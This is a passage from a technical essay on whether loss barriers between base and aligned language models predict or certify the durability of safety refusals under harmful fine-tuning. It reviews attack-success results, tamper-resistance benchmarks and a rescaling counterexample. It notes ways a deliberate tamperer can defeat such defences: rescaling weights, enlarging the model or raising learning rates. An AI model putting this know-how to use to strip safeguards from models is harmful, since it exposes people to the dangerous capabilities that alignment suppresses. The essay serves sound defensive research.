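| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher score was safer at every stage, and Peng and colleagues take this as confirmation. But with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time. The differences are also small. With ten examples, the gap is four points, about twice the variation we would expect from the choice of 520 test requests alone. Variation between training runs, which was large in Cao and colleagues' benign fine-tunes, would add to that uncertainty.

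Llama-2-7B-chat also had the lower attack success rate before fine-tuning, so this simpler measure ranks the two models in the same order without VISAGE. The 12-point difference in VISAGE also meant little in practice, because both models complied with more than 85% of the requests after fine-tuning on ten examples.

The same paper also reports two scores for Vicuna-7B-v1.5: 73.26 and, with the model's default system prompt, 77.37. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says that VISAGE measures "in essence" how well an aligned model resists perturbation. That is safer than calling the score a forecast of durability, because fine-tuning moves a model in directions that random steps rarely sample.

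### From forgetting to refusing

In both unlearning and alignment, training on data without the suppressed material can bring the old behaviour back. The retained pictures in the CIFAR-10 experiment play much the same role as Alpaca does for a chat model.

Unlearning and alignment have different goals, however. Unlearning is meant to remove information, so a network trained without the forgotten examples is a clear target. Alignment mostly leaves the knowledge in place and changes when the model uses it. A chat model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure may still contain that knowledge, and no model trained from scratch provides a standard for how durable its refusals should be. Relearning a forgotten answer word for word may also require more precise weight changes than going back to answering requests the model had refused.

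For this reason, the numerical values of the correlations from unlearning don't carry over to alignment, but the methodological lessons do. Noise can increase distance without increasing resistance, models with very different resistance can all have a barrier of zero, and the ranking of models can depend on the training data. The image experiment also gives a reason to manipulate barriers directly instead of only observing them.

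Some defences for aligned models are designed to change the loss landscape around the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), an analysis of fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, describes one called LoX that extrapolates along an estimated safety direction to reach a flatter region. LoX resembles the distance methods for image classifiers, but its purpose is flatness. According to the analysis, defences of this type make the local basin harder to leave but do not remove the harmful capability elsewhere in the landscape.

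Predictions also depend on who does the further training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, connect the speed of training to the spectral structure of the weights, which is roughly how strongly each weight matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. They use this connection to slow training and prove that the method works on ordinary optimisers. They also prove that someone who knows enough about the method can restore fast training by making the model larger. A score that correctly predicts accidental reversion could therefore fail when someone is deliberately trying to undo the alignment.

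Researchers can now properly test whether barrier height predicts how long alignment lasts, because *TamperBench* (2026) measures how reliably 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights keep refusing harmful requests after various kinds of tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, it selects the most harmful result among versions whose score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%, which excludes models that the tampering broke.

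Researchers could take the models in that set with published base versions and measure the barrier to each base, in both web-text loss and refusal loss. They would also need the L2 distance, the initial attack success rate and the tolerance of random noise, to see whether adding the barrier to these measures improves predictions of durability. TamperBench scores the outcome of tampering, so to measure durability they would also have to record attack success rates during training and find the step at which each model first complies with, say, half the requests.

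Even with all 21 models, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.43 in absolute value for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Models from the same family share data and training methods, so the 21 models would count as fewer than 21 independent cases. To separate the barrier's effect from the effects of data and training methods, researchers could align several copies of one base model, raise the barrier in some while holding distance and initial refusals equal, and give every copy the same further training.

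## Why barrier height alone cannot certify durability

A predictor can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. If aligned models with higher barriers kept their refusals longer on average, a developer could use barrier height to decide which models to test first. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a lower bound on recovery time that depends only on a measurement of the released model. Unlike a predictor, this bound must hold for every model in a stated class and for every kind of further training in a stated family.

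A certificate based on barriers would guarantee that any model with a barrier of a given height keeps refusing for at least a given number of training steps. A single model that has such a barrier but stops refusing sooner would disprove the guarantee. Counterexamples are easy to construct in small networks, because many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function.

### A barrier between identical functions

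Take a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is their product. Suppose alignment training targets an output of 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². The models at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both output 1, so they behave identically. But the midpoint of the line between them is (5.5, 0.55), where the output is 3.025 and the loss is about 4.10. Replacing the second model with (100, 0.01) raises the loss at the midpoint to about 600. The curve ab = 1 connects all three models at zero loss.

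*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) describes the same symmetry in networks of rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, which is why random noise needs to be scaled to each layer. This rescaling also changes the gradient and curvature of the loss, so any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent one as sharp as we like. In a network with one hidden layer, the connected region of nearly constant loss around any minimum has infinite volume, so we can't use volume to determine which of two basins is larger.

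This exact rescaling fails for the smoother units that most transformers use, but transformers have other symmetries. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists several. For example, some pairs of matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product, as a and b do.

### The same barrier with different recovery times

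The two-weight network can also serve as a toy case of alignment. Put the base model at (10, 0), where the output is 0, and the aligned model at (1, 1). The alignment loss, (ab − 1)², is 1 at the base model and 0 at the aligned model, but it rises to 3.16 on the line between them. Now multiply a by α and divide b by α in both models. The output of the mixture at λ becomes

α[(1 − λ)a₀ + λa₁] × (1/α)[(1 − λ)b₀ + λb₁]

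The two factors of α cancel, so every mixture has the same output as before. The whole loss curve stays the same, and so does the barrier, however we define it.

However, gradient descent now moves the two weights at different rates. Suppose that further training returns the output towards 0 by minimising ½(ab)². With learning rate η, each step subtracts η·ab·b from a and η·ab·a from b. Rescaling multiplies the step in b by α and divides b itself by α, so the relative change in b is α² times as large, while the relative change in a shrinks by the same factor. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first step lowers b by 1% when α = 1 and by 9% when α = 3.

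| α | Base model | Aligned model | Highest alignment loss on the line | Steps until the output is 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (1, 1) | 3.16 | 50 |
| 3 | (30, 0) | (3, 0.333) | 3.16 | 8 |
| 10 | (100, 0) | (10, 0.1) | 3.16 | 1 |

All three aligned models compute the same function and have the same barrier, so a certificate covering all three could guarantee only one step.

The barrier also depends on the base model's weights, which further training never uses. The aligned model at (10, 0.1) reverts in one step whatever its base model was. Its barrier is the one in the table when the base model is at (100, 0). A base model at (10, 0) computes the same function as the one at (100, 0), but the alignment loss falls all the way along the line from it to the aligned model, so there is no barrier.

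These calculations follow from the symmetry that Dinh and colleagues described and are not a published result about aligned language models. The cancellation holds for any linear change of weights that preserves a network's function, because applying the change to both endpoints also applies it to every mixture between them.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that if function-preserving changes to a model leave a measurement the same, no certificate based on that measurement can guarantee more training steps than the equivalent version that needs the fewest. They apply this to measures of how much information a model retains. Applying it to barriers also requires rescaling the base and aligned models together.

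The learning rate also matters. At a rate of 1, the aligned model at (1, 1) loses its whole output in a single step too. But steep directions limit how high the rate can go before training becomes unstable. Rosati and colleagues relied on that limit in their earlier work on slowing training. They showed that a developer can raise a model's curvature by any amount without changing the function it computes, which forces whoever trains it next to take smaller steps.

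### Rescaling real language models

In a small experiment, Rosati and colleagues made six rescaled versions of Pythia-14M, a 14-million-weight language model, that all produced the same outputs. They trained each version to memorise 128 random pairings of items and tokens, using the same batches in the same order. The slowest version needed 1,825 steps to reach the target loss and the fastest needed 865.

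*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argued that filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data makes a model more resistant to tampering. For their larger experiment, Rosati and colleagues took two models from that work, each with 6.9 billion weights, one pretrained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They trained both on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, then repeated the test after rescaling each model without changing its outputs. The table gives the median number of updates and the average accuracies over three runs.

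| Model | Updates to 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Before rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaling the filtered model closed the gap in training accuracy, and rescaling the unfiltered model made it the slower of the two. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once we account for the choice of weights.

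The results do not fully support that conclusion. On new questions, the rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the original unfiltered one. The original difference in speed was only 25 updates, the interval at which the researchers recorded accuracy. The reversal in speed is clearer, because all three runs of the slowed model took longer than any run of the original filtered model.

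Rosati and colleagues also made the filtered model recover faster and the unfiltered one recover more slowly, but they did not look for the fastest version of each, which is the comparison their theorem requires. They tested one task with plain gradient descent, one learning rate and one training budget. They did not measure a barrier, and they leave open whether barriers or mode connectivity could support a certificate. The models also differed in pretraining data rather than alignment training, so the experiment shows that recovery speed can depend on the choice of weights, but not that it does so among ordinary aligned models.

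A higher learning rate can remove some of these slowdowns. In another of their experiments, shrinking one frozen matrix in a small classifier kept it from relearning its task within 500 steps. They prove that raising the learning rate by a matching factor reproduces the original fast run exactly. A model that seems durable at one learning rate may therefore not be durable at another.

### Removing barriers by matching symmetries

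Part of the barrier between two transformers trained from different random starts can come from how their weights are arranged rather than from what the models compute. Symmetry matching tries to remove this part by transforming the weights to make them more similar, without changing what either model computes, before interpolating between them. The oldest such transformation is reordering neurons. Theus and colleagues added others, including rotations of the vector that carries information from layer to layer. Their method lowered the barrier from 1.69 to zero between image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, and from 4.35 to 0.41 between two small GPT-2 models. Reordering alone lowered the GPT-2 barrier to 1.58.

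Li and Shen extended this to larger models by changing both endpoints in the ways that most reduce the loss on the line between them. The table gives the barriers they measured on Wikipedia text between independently trained Pythia models.

| Weights in each model | No matching | Matching similar weights | Matching by loss on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
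| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 4.60 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls about a hundredfold, while a barrier of 0.23 means it falls by about a fifth. Neither model's outputs changed, so most of the original barrier can't have reflected a difference between the functions the two models compute.

The barrier that remains after matching is harder to interpret, because the search may have missed a better match. Li and Shen prove that changing both models can achieve no more than changing one, yet changing both lowered the barrier between the largest models in the table from 0.28 to 0.23, so the search must have worked better in that case. The barrier between OLMo-7B models remained much higher than the barrier between Pythia models of similar size. Li and Shen suggest this may be due to differences in training data,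 initialisation or optimisation.

The models in these pairs are unrelated, unlike a base model and its aligned version. But the same search could help explain the large barriers between Qwen2.5 base models and their descendants trained on code. If matching removed one of those barriers, the barrier would not be evidence that long training had produced a fundamentally different function.

*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) argues that symmetries make raw distance, connectivity and flatness hard to interpret, and *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar argument about flatness. Removing symmetries before measuring the barrier is sensible for comparing functions, but the remaining barrier doesn't measure durability. With a perfect search over symmetries, it would be the same for every rescaled version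 of a model, while those versions could still revert at very different speeds.

### Routes around the barrier

Even a real barrier on the straight line between two models does not rule out a low-loss path elsewhere. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models that had a substantial barrier on the line between them, and found curves connecting them along which the loss stayed low. But they also constructed a case, in a very narrow network, where two optimisers, AdamW and Muon, reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects. For sufficiently wide two-layer networks, however, they proved that the solutions allowed by either optimiser's built-in constraints form one connected set.

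Gradient descent doesn't need to find a curve around a barrier in advance, because each step follows the local slope. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, saved image classifiers during training and measured the loss on the line from each checkpoint to the final network. For two of them, a barrier appeared after about 16 of 62,560 steps and lasted for thousands more. Both still reached their final weights, so the barrier did not stop them, even though it was in the loss on the task they were learning.

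In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) took some image classifiers with a loss barrier between their initial and final weights and restarted training from the top of the barrier. The restarted networks trained faster than the originals and ended up more accurate. Across many other changes to the training, the shape of the loss along the line from initial to final weights did not reliably predict final accuracy. These findings concern training from random weights, and pretraining on a large image collection consistently removed the barriers.

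Further training minimises its own loss, which need not lead back to the base model. In the two-weight example with α = 1, it moves the aligned model from (1, 1) towards (0, 0). By the time the output has halved, the weights are about (0.71, 0.71), and their distance from the base model has grown from 9.06 to 9.32. The alignment loss has risen to only about 0.25, and it never comes near 3.16 because the output falls from 1 towards 0 without passing through the high outputs on the straight line.

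A barrier would be a stronger obstacle if it surrounded the aligned model in every direction and appeared in the fine-tuning loss. Rosati and colleagues, in their work on slowing training, considered trapping gradient descent in a poor local minimum of this kind. They rejected the idea because such minima are rare in deep networks and computationally very hard to find, and noisy training can escape them.

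### When the barrier may still be informative

The best reply to the two-weight counterexample is that an aligned model is produced from its base model by gradual training, not sudden rescaling. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) study gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and identify quantities that it keeps constant whatever the training data. One such quantity in the two-weight network is a² − b², which is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1). Gradient flow therefore can't move the network from one pair of weights to the other, even though both pairs compute the same function.

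For the base model at (10, 0), the quantity is 100. Gradient flow from there to an output of 1 would end almost exactly at (10, 0.1), with no barrier on the way. The toy barrier of 3.16 exists only because the model at (1, 1) is not a descendant of that base model. A barrier between a real base model and its direct descendant is therefore harder to dismiss as a mere change of coordinates.

Marcotte and colleagues found similar conserved quantities in attention layers. With ordinary gradient steps, these quantities drift more as the number of steps and the square of the learning rate grow, as long as the gradients stay bounded. For a simplified version of Adam, they generally found no conserved quantities, so this protection isn't guaranteed for language models. But a large rescaling would still have to move the weights far. Multiplying a matrix by ten moves it by nine times its own length,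 and ordinary alignment training changes the weights much less.

Barrier height could thus help to predict durability among direct descendants, even though it can't certify it for models in general. A fair comparison would need to meet these conditions:

- The aligned models should come from one base checkpoint, and nobody should have rescaled, reordered or otherwise rewritten any of them since. Even routine conversions count. Before matching, for instance, Li and Shen fold the scaling factors of normalisation layers into neighbouring matrices, which changes the weights but not the outputs.
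- The alignment runs should use the same optimiser. Zhang and colleagues found that AdamW and Muon leave visibly different patterns in the weights of GPT-2 models, so a difference in barriers could come from the optimiser rather than from the alignment.
- The further training should match in data, optimiser, number of steps and choice of which weights to train. Each model should also get the same search over learning rates, in case a single rate happens to suit one of them.

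Researchers could check the result by rescaling a base model and its aligned version together, which leaves the barrier unchanged, and then repeating the further training. If recovery times varied more between rescaled copies of one model than between different models, the original ranking would depend heavily on how the weights were scaled. Even a ranking that passed this check could fail if someone rescaled the weights to undo the alignment faster.
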